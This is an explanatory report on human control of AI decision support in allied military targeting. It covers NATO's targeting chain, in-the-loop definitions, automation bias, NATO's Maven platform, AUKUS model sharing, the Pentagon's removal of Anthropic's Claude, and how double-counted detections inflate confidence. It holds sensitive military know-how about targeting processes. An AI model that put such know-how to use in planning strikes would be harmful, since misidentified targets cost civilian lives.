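# Human Oversight and Trust in Allied Military Targeting with AI

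## How a strike is decided and where people control it

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack and by what means, then check the result. Allied forces increasingly do this through connected computer systems, some of which use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in sensor data or suggest what to strike. An officer from one state can then decide to use force based on information from another state's software.

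Suppose states A and B belong to the same coalition. A's software analyses drone video and labels a truck at the edge of a village as a rocket launcher. It attaches a confidence score of 0.91 (the model's own measure of how certain the label is) and recommends a strike. The nearest armed aircraft belongs to B, so one of B's officers must approve the strike before the pilot may release a weapon. The officer has a map, a still image, the score and a suggested bomb. Nobody in B's forces has examined the model, which A keeps classified. B does not know which images A trained it on or how often it mistakes a truck loaded with pipes for a launcher. If the truck is a launcher, it will probably be gone in ten minutes.

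### The targeting chain

The targeting chain, which soldiers often call the kill chain, runs from detecting an object to striking it and assessing the result. For fast-moving cases, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. People have decisions to make at each step.

In the find step, a sensor detects something and a person decides whether it merits further attention or a change to the day's plan. In the fix step, staff identify the object and establish exactly where it is, usually by directing more sensors at it and combining their reports. They also make a first estimate of the risk and work out how long the opportunity will last. Bombs that fly to a set of coordinates need a very precise position, which certified specialists produce. NATO itself lacks this capability and relies on member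 states for it, so one ally's strike can depend on another's technical work even when no AI is involved.

During tracking, staff assign sensors to keep the object in view, and analysts watch how civilians nearby come and go. They have to judge whether it is still the same truck and whether anyone has walked up to it. Most formal decisions come in the target step. Staff check the restrictions on the strike, match a weapon to the intended effect and finish the risk assessment, then a commander gives or refuses final approval. People keep watching during the engagement, because they should call it off if the object turns out not to be military or if the expected harm to civilians becomes excessive. Afterwards they exploit any opening the strike created and assess what it did, and a commander may order another attack.

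B's officer joins at the target step, after people and software in A have found, fixed and tracked the truck. The officer bases the decision mostly on the conclusions reached in A.

### Days or minutes

Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners already know about and can work on for days or longer. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the material on each target, and in NATO a headquarters above the task force coordinates that check. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, normally under the task force commander, then validates the target. Validation covers the credibility of the sources as well as the law and the commander's aims, so someone can ask at this stage where a partner's information came from.

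Dynamic targeting deals with targets that are identified too late for that process or appear without warning. NATO places it within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, but approval can be much quicker. Lieutenant General Hesterman, a US commander in the air campaign against Islamic State, said most unplanned strikes were approved within minutes (Washington Times, 2015). Some lawmakers and former pilots still thought the rules were too strict, because targets sometimes got away while pilots waited.

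The two methods overlap. Planners may prepare a strike in advance without setting its time, and the force then carries it out by the dynamic method. On paper, staff must still develop and validate an unexpected target, but they have far less time, and NATO accepts that a time-sensitive target may call for a higher level of risk. The truck is a target of this kind. If B had two days, it could ask A for the raw video, send its own drone or consult an analyst who knows what local farmers drive, but in ten minutes it may have time for only one of these or none.

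### What the officer has to settle

Positive identification means recognizing a target from its observed characteristics with "reasonable certainty" that it is a valid military objective. NATO's definition has two components, function and location, so the truck's coordinates may be perfect while its label is wrong. Allies have differed over when identification takes place. Italy entered a reservation to an earlier edition of the doctrine, NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), holding that in dynamic targeting staff acquire positive identification at the fix step. On that reading, B's officer receives an identification that has already been made.

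A collateral damage estimate approximates the unintended casualties and destruction that a strike may cause. NATO has no method of its own and normally uses the American one. Certified analysts consider where the target is and how close it is to civilian objects, then look for other weapons, methods or times of attack that would reduce the damage. The states that use a weapon typically keep its technical data, so other allies may not have access to it. NATO intends the estimate "to aid and not replace" the commander's judgement. The estimate also assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If the truck belongs to a farmer, the estimate would not count the farmer as a bystander, because the truck he is sitting in is the target.

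Rules of engagement are orders that set out when and how forces may use force. For NATO operations, the North Atlantic Council, where all members sit, approves them. Targeting guidance may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never looser. States also have their own rules, which they may keep secret. According to the preface to a handbook on the subject from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, participants in international courses and war games often know a classified national set of rules that they may not release to other nations. A recommendation from one state's software can hardly reflect rules that another state has never shown to it.

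A named commander with engagement authority, which NATO calls "target engagement authority", must approve each strike. The commander may be able to delegate this authority within limits that depend on the type of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage. Strikes beyond those limits go back up the chain of command for approval. In close air support, even the controller who directs the aircraft may hold the authority. The level at which decisions are made can change during a war. In the coalition against Islamic State, the commander of US Central Command at first decided how much risk to civilians was acceptable in a strike. The coalition later let the task force commander or a deputy decide, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*.

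### The red card

In a coalition, each state can also add national caveats, which limit what others may do with its forces or its information. A national representative at the headquarters can invoke them and veto that nation's part in a strike. Coalition officers came to call this veto the red card. Jacobsen and Andersen (2019), in *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare*, trace it through two decades of air campaigns by NATO and US-led coalitions. A central US headquarters assigns a target to a jet, and a team from the nation that contributed the jet must approve the strike. NATO removed the term "Red Card Holder" from its doctrine in 2021 but kept the power. The national representative can consult legal, policy and targeting advisers, and refers any target beyond the delegated limits to the capital.

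The veto covers only the holder's own forces. B can keep its aircraft out of the strike, but the coalition may find others to carry it out. The representative can check the target against B's law, rules and tolerance for civilian harm, but must rely almost entirely on what A has sent to judge whether the truck is a launcher at all.

### Three roles for AI

AI can detect objects, recommend targets or actions, or engage targets by itself. In the example, A's software does the first two when it finds a launcher in the video and proposes a strike with a particular bomb. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, while a person makes the formal decision.

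Such systems can be used at nearly every step of a strike. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute, AI-enabled tools in Palantir's Maven Smart System, a US platform, spot, classify and follow objects, rank courses of action, match forces to tasks, estimate collateral damage and assess strikes afterwards. Automation varies by task, and RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in the 2026 US strikes on Iran unclear. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, cites a Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in designating targets.

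Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, point out that the word "support" assumes the system benefits the human decision-maker, when in many instances it appears to diminish the human role. They also distinguish software that follows fixed rules from newer systems that learn statistical patterns from large datasets. Armed forces have long used rule-based software, for instance to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input always gives the same output. The newer systems are often hard to follow from input to output, so B might struggle to understand A's model even if A handed it over.

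The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, essentially defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) shows that the category can depend on how the user chooses to operate the weapon. Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive says an operator still has to make the final call on each target. Without that step, the same drone would be an autonomous weapon, and an ally could not tell the difference by looking at the hardware.

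The definitions cover weapons, but much of the AI in the chain is in other systems. According to Just Security, it is unclear where software that plans and proposes military action would fall under the directive. The White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person is "in the loop" when the system can use force only on that person's command. A person is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself under a supervisor who can override it, and "out of the loop" when it acts with no human input. The first two correspond roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

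*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop using these terms. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, first objects that whether someone is in or on the loop depends on which process is being described. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. The more serious objection is that the terms set no standard for what the person contributes, so someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as in the loop.

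One of DiNapoli's examples comes close to that. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises the weapon. Few people would want a longer pause with mortar rounds already in the air, and the example does not settle how long an officer needs before approving a strike on a parked truck. It does show that an operator can follow the approval procedure while exercising almost no judgement.

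Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect even people who have time to check. In a report on AI decision support, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders about this bias, especially under stress. It adds that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The combination is a problem for B's officer, who cannot tell whether this village resembles anything in the training data of A's model.

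Control also depends partly on people who never see the target. DiNapoli cites the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The case involved neither AI nor an ally, but the designers of AI targeting systems also shape what an operator can notice and correct. In the example, all the designers work for A.

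Witnesses raised a similar concern with members of the US Congress in September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A more demanding test of human control is whether a person can, in practice, understand, change or stop a use of force. States word their official standards differently, but this test is easy to apply to B's officer. The officer can stop the strike, at least as far as B's aircraft are concerned, and can change some things, such as the weapon or the hour, if the truck stays put. The officer is least able to understand the strike, because the reasons for the label lie inside a model that B has never seen.

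Any alliance that works this way has two questions to answer. The first is whether humans still control a strike when the people who could question the identification serve in one army and the person who approves the strike serves in another. The second is what could justify an officer in relying on a system that the officer's own state may not inspect. Answering one question does not answer the other. For example, B might have excellent evidence that A's model is accurate but give its officer no time to question a particular label, or it might give the officer plenty of time but nothing to check the label against.

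## How allied sensors, software and weapons are connected

Allied forces can connect their targeting systems in four main ways. A state can send an ally finished intelligence reports or live tracks of a moving object's position. The allies can also log in to the same software platform or give each other AI models. Most operations use more than one of these methods, and the choice determines how much of the evidence the receiving state gets.

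### One detection, from camera to bomb

In the earlier example of the truck, some information can be lost as it passes from one system to the next. When A's model detects the truck in the drone video, the software stores the label "rocket launcher", the score of 0.91, the time, the position and the model version.

An analyst in A watches the clip. She accepts the label but types in a comment box that a tarpaulin covers most of the truck bed and that the tubes look short for a launcher. A now has the video, the model version, the score and her doubts in one place.

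A must first decide what it may release to B. The full video would reveal how good the drone's camera is, so A sends one still image. It keeps the model secret, including its version. The message also omits the comment, because the two states' message format has no field for it. B's system converts the message into a red symbol on a map, which the officer can click to see the still, the label and the score.

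B's officer approves the strike, and a specialist works out the target's exact coordinates. The pilot receives them with a short description of the target. The bomb receives only the coordinates and a few settings, and it will hit that spot regardless of what is there.

Nobody in this chain was careless, and A had good reasons to protect its camera and its model. But B's officer does not know the analyst had doubts, so has no particular reason to call her.

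### Finished intelligence reports

Allies exchanged finished reports long before AI. The receiving ally gets a conclusion, often with a picture and a phrase about how confident the analysts are. It does not normally get the raw data or the explanations the analysts rejected, although its staff can ask for them if there is time.

States withhold much of this material to protect the people, sensors and techniques that produced it. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called in November 2022 for allies to revise Cold War sharing rules and remove outdated restrictions. It accepted that sharing always carries some risk, but thought it riskier for allies to have no common picture of the threats they face.

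AI makes these reports harder to judge, because a phrase such as "launcher identified" may now come from an analyst, a model or both. According to Developments Today's *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*, allies need to know how their partners train models, how they attribute AI-assisted products and what confidence thresholds they accept. Otherwise, two reports can use the same words and look compatible but rest on different assumptions. For example, one state might report every launcher its model identifies with confidence above 0.7, and another only those above 0.95.

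*Shared Responsibility*, a commentary in The National Interest, argued that work on military AI in coalitions had focused on broad principles and technical matters such as standard data labels. That work did not settle how commanders should make decisions when several nations' systems pass outputs to each other's operators. In the truck example, a standard label that helps B's computer read the word "launcher" would not help B's officer decide whether to believe it.

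### Live tracks

NATO aircraft, ships and air-defence units exchange tracks over data links such as Link 16, an encrypted radio network. A Link 16 track gives an object's position, course, speed and identity, such as friend, hostile or unknown. It also includes a quality number from 0 to 15, which rates the precision of the position but not the certainty of the identity.

Unlike a written report, the track stays current. If the truck drives off, B's officer sees the symbol move. But the officer may have no picture of the truck. If A combined data from several sensors before sending the track, B sees one symbol even if the sensors disagreed about what the object was. A's operator can express some doubt by choosing "suspect" instead of "hostile", but the track does not include the reason for the choice.

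Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review announced a Digital Targeting Web to connect the country's forces more closely. It is due in 2027 and has more than £1 billion of funding. The aim is that a sensor in one service can find a target and the best-placed weapon in any service can strike it.

### NATO's Maven Smart System

A shared platform is software that staff from several states log in to to work on the same data. NATO's main example is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir makes. It grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017. Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, according to *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of a NATO version on 25 March 2025, as it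 announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The agency's main customer was Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations.

Maven collects data from systems that previously could not exchange it easily. These include older command systems, applications from other companies and custom software, according to a NATO explanation quoted by the defence publisher Janes. Maven arranges the data in a common structure and displays it on a map, and users can apply AI models to it. NATO expected the models to help with intelligence, targeting and planning. For example, the platform would quickly flag forces from Russia's elite 76th Air Assault Division if they appeared near the Estonian border, according to Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*. Maven can also point out possible weaknesses in defence plans.

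*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. The comparison does not show whether 20 people could examine each target as carefully as 2,000.

By June 2026, NATO had integrated 15 systems into its version in less than a year. In *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, another AFCEA article, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, named three of the platform's data sources: NATO's joint targeting system, its Intelligence Functional Services and Joint Operations Center Watch. Users had also built about 50 apps on the platform. Companies from France, Germany, Finland and Britain had connected their products, and NATO's innovation accelerator had just picked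 ten more prototypes from 425 applications.

The platform had more than 10,000 users by July 2026, although the team behind it had only eight people. In November, Forces News's *Melting the frozen middle* reported that everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it and that NATO planned to extend it to the rest of the organisation. Colonel Arnel David of the US Army, who directs the task force, said senior commanders supported it. He had more trouble with officers of his own rank, some of whom preferred to keep using PowerPoint.

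Maven does not yet connect every allied sensor to every allied weapon. David told AFCEA that his team was "moving out to connect a multinational sensor-shooter kill chain". Lubecke said the goal was for machines to pass data directly to each other and for people to get involved only when they have to, while keeping enough control to change the outcome if a fight goes badly.

A shared platform could serve B's officer much better than a message with one still image. If A uploaded the full video and the analyst's comment, the officer could open both and question the analyst. But A decides what to upload, and the platform gives each user access according to identity, permissions and need to know. It can also enforce a nation's restrictions automatically, such as by keeping an image marked "not for targeting" out of targeting work. Two officers looking at the same map may therefore have access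 to different evidence for the same symbol, and neither may know what the other can see.

Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that, according to David, the system complies with STANAG 4774 and 4778, the NATO standards for attaching security labels to data. These labels help the software decide who may open a file, but they do not include the error rate of the model behind a detection.

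### What "full capability" covers

Sources disagree about how far the rollout has progressed. Rozouvan writes that Maven reached "full operational capability" on 22 June 2026, while Forces News still referred to "initial operating capability" at the end of November. NATO's own statement, republished by its Joint Warfare Centre as *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), gives the same date but adds the word "technical". Four days later, NATO's communications agency wrote that the system met all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. The same statement describes introducing the system across subordinate headquarters as a further step, so the milestone concerns the software more than its use by every staff.

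NATO's Security Accreditation Board gave Maven full approval to run on the alliance's classified network. David said this allowed NATO to use it for "everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". Security accreditation covers whether a system protects the information on it, so an accredited platform can still run a model that confuses farm trucks with launchers. NATO's Maven supports any AI model, including models from France's Mistral AI and the US company Meta, so the platform's approval is little evidence that a model added later is accurate.

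NATO says it tested Maven extensively. In May 2026 it used the system in Steadfast Deterrence, a command exercise involving staff from all 32 member states, according to *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 concludes*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. The centre's commander, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, said his staff had tested automated scripting and the responses of the opposing forces. Both help to run a war game, but testing them would not show how well Maven identifies real targets. In March 2026, Janes quoted an official who urged care over the way Maven was "pouring data in and pulling data out".

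### Four coalition uses

CSET's *Coalition Operations* (September 2026), by Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, examines four uses of decision-support systems that could help allies fight together, with Maven as the main example.

CSET looks at the common operating picture, a single display of where friendly and enemy forces are. Coalitions have often struggled to build one because their networks were incompatible. CSET also looks at coalition targeting decisions, where software can combine information that staff would otherwise have to collect from separate systems.

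Another use is foreign disclosure, the process of deciding which classified information a state may give to an ally. The rules are complex, and software that applies them quickly could get the still image of the truck to B before the truck leaves, but it could also remove the analyst's comment more quickly. Whether B benefits depends on the rules the software applies and whether B can tell that something is missing.

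The last use of AI that CSET lists is real-time translation, which could prevent serious mistakes. Language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents in the field. The translation would have to preserve the difference between "a launcher" and "probably a launcher", which people also lose when they translate in a hurry.

CSET concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. States restrict what they share, their technical and security standards differ, and they do not fully trust their partners or the technology. NATO's experience with Maven supports this, since approval times evidently depend on more than the software. Security accreditation can take 18 months on US networks, but NATO Maven received initial accreditation in six months and full approval in a year.

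Even if a political agreement allowed A to release its video, its model and all its comments, B might still not know how accurate the model is in villages like this one unless someone had measured it.

### The AUKUS trials

B has the best chance of doing this if A hands over the model itself. B can then run it on its own test images, count the errors and compare versions. But B may still not receive A's training images, and a model that works well with A's camera may do worse with B's because the pictures differ in angle, sharpness or colour.

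Australia, Britain and the United States have tried this through their security partnership, AUKUS, building on earlier British and American experiments. According to the UK government, a joint team of 30 AI and autonomy specialists took a shared "AI Toolbox" to Project Convergence, an exercise at Fort Irwin in the United States, in November 2022. The toolbox combined data from British and American uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles, and specialists could use it to label the data and retrain models on computers in the field. Four weeks later, part of the team applied what it had learned on Salisbury Plain in England, where the surroundings were quite different.

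Australia took part in the trial that followed in April 2023. *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023), from the Australian Department of Defence, reports that the three countries exchanged AI models and used them on each other's drones. They also retrained models while the drones were in the air. The British statement, which Security & Defence PLuS reproduces as *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), says the three countries' drones and vehicles worked together as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time. Forces News adds that the partners quickly updated their joint models to recognise new targets. The equipment on the ground included British Warrior armoured vehicles and a BMP, an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc.

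The trial showed that close allies can share models when they want to and change them very quickly. It was a reconnaissance mission, so it did not test whether an officer should approve a strike on the basis of a partner's model. Quick changes are useful if an enemy brings out a vehicle that was not in the model's training data, but they also mean that the model on a drone when it lands may differ from the one engineers tested before take-off. If the models on two drones are retrained separately, they may differ by the end of the day even if they were identical at the start. To know which version detected the truck, B would need the detection's provenance, which is the record of the sensor, model version and people that produced it.

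A later trial, TORVICE, moved from drones to robotic ground vehicles. In *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024), the Australian Department of Defence quotes Shane Canney, one of its senior scientists, as saying that seeing how the vehicles reacted in contested environments would help the partners improve the system so that it could overcome attacks. This matters for shared models too, because a model that performs well on a clear day over Salisbury Plain may perform badly when an enemy interferes with its sensors.

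Exchanges like these will be harder to arrange among 32 countries. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) warned that some members of an alliance may have no AI capabilities, and that those that do would face political barriers to sharing the sensitive data needed to develop and operate them. AUKUS has only three members, and they already share a great deal of intelligence. The example of A and B is closer to the usual case, in which a country keeps its model and shares only the outputs.

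### Who controls shared software

NATO insists that it controls its version of Maven. David told AFCEA that the alliance owns all its data, keeps it on its own servers in its own data centre and controls every software update, which he called "full sovereignty". Fiona Bradley of Palantir said that NATO owns the software and operates it with its own personnel. When a nation supplies intelligence with restrictions on its use, NATO staff build those restrictions into the system.

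The question of who can restrict or switch off allied systems became more urgent in October 2026. On 13 October, Kyiv accused Washington of slowing down Starshield, a satellite communications service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk said the US military decided the limits, and President Trump denied responsibility, according to *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a news summary from Fox and Lion. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, called the disruptions "extremely concerning" but said neither his company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven AI system.

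Mosley is probably right on the narrow point. A satellite service depends on equipment that the supplier operates every day, whereas software on NATO's own servers can keep running if the supplier stops providing support. But a military platform also needs security fixes, and its models need retraining as an enemy changes its equipment. NATO can decide whether to install an update and still depend on Palantir to write it. David has said that Palantir's engineers provide the software and system models, while military users build applications on top.

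Mosley's assurance did not convince everyone, and France and Germany have not adopted Maven for their own forces. *Palantir versichert Europa* (Seyfferth, 2026) reported both the assurance and the German armed forces' continued decision to do without the software. French and German officers still deal with Maven at NATO. A French general received the letter confirming that it met NATO's requirements, and a German commands the exercise centre that praised it.

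### Removing a supplier: the Anthropic dispute

A system can also lose a supplier while it is in use. This happened in 2026, when the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude, the AI model made by the US company Anthropic.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, as Press Rundown reports in *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth formally determined on 3 March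 that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and that three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had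 not responded by the next day, when Bot Mutiny published *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The dispute was about contract terms and trust, and an ally would have had no say in either. Suppose A's targeting software had included Claude and A had to replace it within six months. B's officer might still receive recommendations in the same format and with the same kind of score, but from a different model. What B had learned about the old model's mistakes would be of little use, and A might not tell B about the change.

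The appeals court's reasoning resembles the concerns of European critics of Palantir. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagrees with the ruling. But if the US government worries that an American company could alter a model it relies on, other governments can reasonably worry too. They also have to consider what Washington might demand of the company.

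### The search for sovereign AI

CSET found that the action against Anthropic had made allies more worried about whether US suppliers are reliable. The action, along with doubts about American support for its allies, has encouraged governments to look for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that they or companies in their region control.

France is developing a military platform called Arcadia, which it tested during a NATO exercise in June 2026. In July, President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with Arcadia as the starting point (Stanciuc, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, 2026). Within two months, internal notes showed that officials in Berlin feared they would simply exchange dependence on the United States for dependence on France (Stanciuc, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*, 2026).

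France still hopes to have a version of Arcadia ready for field use by mid-2027. Germany has drawn up its own shortlist, which leaves out Palantir, and the Netherlands wants to have a European alternative to its current Palantir software within two years. These plans appear in a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* (2026). One person familiar with the German plans told Reuters the options would not match Palantir's capabilities but should meet about 80% of Germany's needs within a year. Some officials say no European product yet equals Palantir's in scale and operational experience. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister for arms procurement, said Europe's knowledge was plentiful but "very fragmented".

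The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, wants European allies to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States, and security of supply is only one of the reasons. It says Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would keep following principles the allies had agreed. In its view, the second Trump administration has since put speed ahead of many of the concerns behind those principles.

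The German Marshall Fund (2026) warns that conflicting standards and pressure for sovereignty could split the transatlantic defence technology market, and that allies will struggle to field compatible systems without at least a basic standard for particular military uses. CSET also expects sovereign systems to complicate future operations.

If B builds its own platform, its engineers can examine the models on it and nobody abroad can withdraw them. But B's officer, who has to approve the strike, could have less information about the truck, because A's drone found it. If A and B no longer share a platform, A's detection may reach B as a short report or a symbol on a map, and the officer may lose access to video that both sides could previously open. To avoid that, the two states would have to agree to send the video, the model version and the analyst's comments with the detection, and build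 both platforms to display them.

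## How errors and confidence scores travel between allied systems

Suppose A and B have linked their platforms, and B's officer receives a second report that also labels the truck a launcher. The officer will probably feel more confident. How much more confident the officer should be depends partly on how rare launchers are and how often each detector makes mistakes, but mostly on whether the second report contains new evidence.

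### What a second alert adds

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before an alert, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the detector flags launchers divided by the rate at which it flags anything else.

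For example, if one detected vehicle in 20 in an area is a missile launcher, the prior odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 19. A's detector flags 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 10% of other vehicles, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. After one alert the odds are 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. The detector is right about 90% of vehicles of either kind, but other vehicles are so much more common than launchers that about two alerts in three are false.

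B's detector, which is equally accurate, now flags the same vehicle. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the officer can multiply the odds by 9 again, which brings them to 81 to 19, a probability of 81%. But if B's alert repeats A's, it would have arrived whatever the vehicle was, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 32%.

Partial copying gives a result between the two. Suppose B's system copies A's result half the time and otherwise judges independently. When A has flagged a real launcher, B flags it too in 95% of cases (always when it copies, and 90% of the time when it judges independently). When A has wrongly flagged another vehicle, B repeats the mistake in 55% of cases. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.55, about 1.7, so B's flag raises the probability that the vehicle is a launcher to only 45%.

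The same results in a population of 4,000 vehicles, of which 200 are launchers:

| Evidence | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Chance that a flagged vehicle is a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's alert alone | 180 | 380 | 32% |
| A's alert, repeated by B | 180 | 380 | 32% |
| Both alerts, B copying half the time | 171 | 209 | 45% |
| Both alerts, fully independent | 162 | 38 | 81% |

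Whenever B's system also raises an alert, the officer sees two alerts from two states, whether the true probability is 32%, 45% or 81%. Software that assumed the alerts were independent would show 81% every time. A third alert would raise the displayed probability to 97%, even if all three came from the same few seconds of video.

The probability that a flagged vehicle is a launcher also depends on how common launchers are in the area. If only one vehicle in 200 were a launcher, that probability would be about 4% after one alert and about 29% after two independent alerts. Somebody has to estimate how common launchers are, and two allies with different intelligence may reach different probabilities from the same alerts.

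### How one observation becomes several

Engineers call this mistake double counting. It is a familiar problem in distributed data fusion, where many computers combine their estimates but none has all the original measurements.

Allies can duplicate a detection without meaning to. A posts its detection on the shared platform. An analyst in B reads it and mentions a launcher in the daily report on the district. A third ally's software reads the report and puts its own symbol on the map. B's officer then finds three entries with different senders, times and reference numbers, and has no reason to suspect that they all come from one clip. To find out, the officer would need the provenance of each entry.

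*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) describes the same difficulty in networks of vehicles that share estimates of other road users' positions. So much data moves in so many directions that nobody can keep track of which sensor contributed what. The paper also shows that errors can be linked even when nobody has copied anything. If two trackers both assume that a vehicle will keep going straight, both will be wrong in the same way when it turns. Sensors can also interfere with each other.

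Feedback makes double counting worse. The textbook *State Estimation* (2026) calls it circular reasoning when two systems take turns sending each other their estimates and treat each one they receive as new information. Suppose A and B have each measured the position of the parked truck once, with a typical error of 10 metres. If the measurements are independent, combining them properly gives an error of about 7 metres. But if the systems keep exchanging and combining their latest estimates, A's system will report an error of 3.5 metres after four messages, although nobody has measured the truck's position again.

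False precision can also make a system slow to respond to new evidence. In a simulation by Forsling and colleagues, a car and a truck tracked a van approaching a junction and shared their estimates. When they ignored the overlap between those estimates, the combined track worked well at first. It then became so overconfident that it gave new measurements too little weight and overshot the van's left turn. Similarly, B's officer could still see a confirmed launcher on the map after new video had started to suggest it was a farm truck.

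### What covariance intersection does and costs

If B knew exactly how A's errors were related to its own, it could calculate the best combination of the two estimates, but allies will seldom know this. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is a method for combining estimates when the relationship is unknown.

For a single quantity, such as how far north the truck is, let P₁ and P₂ be the variances of the two estimates. A variance is the square of the typical error, so a small variance means a precise estimate. Software that assumes independence adds the precisions:

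1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the software normally chooses the value that gives the smallest combined error. Because the two weights add up to 1, any information that both estimates contain counts only once. Forsling and colleagues prove that the resulting variance is never smaller than the true variance, however closely the errors are linked. The proof assumes that neither ally understates its own error. If A does, the combined variance may be too small as well.

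Covariance intersection can lose precision. If A and B can each place the truck to within 10 metres, the method still gives 10 metres, because the estimates might be copies. If they were in fact independent, B could have combined them to get 7 metres. When one estimate is simply better than the other, the method usually keeps the better one and ignores the other.

Covariance intersection does better when the allies' sensors have different weaknesses. Suppose A's estimate is good to 10 metres from north to south but only 50 metres from east to west, and B's is the other way round. Covariance intersection gives about 14 metres in both directions, much better than either ally's estimate alone. Treating the errors as independent would give about 10 metres, but that figure would be right only if they really were independent. In practice, the wider margin might lead B to take another look before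 striking, or to leave a real launcher alone because the position is not accurate enough for the weapon.

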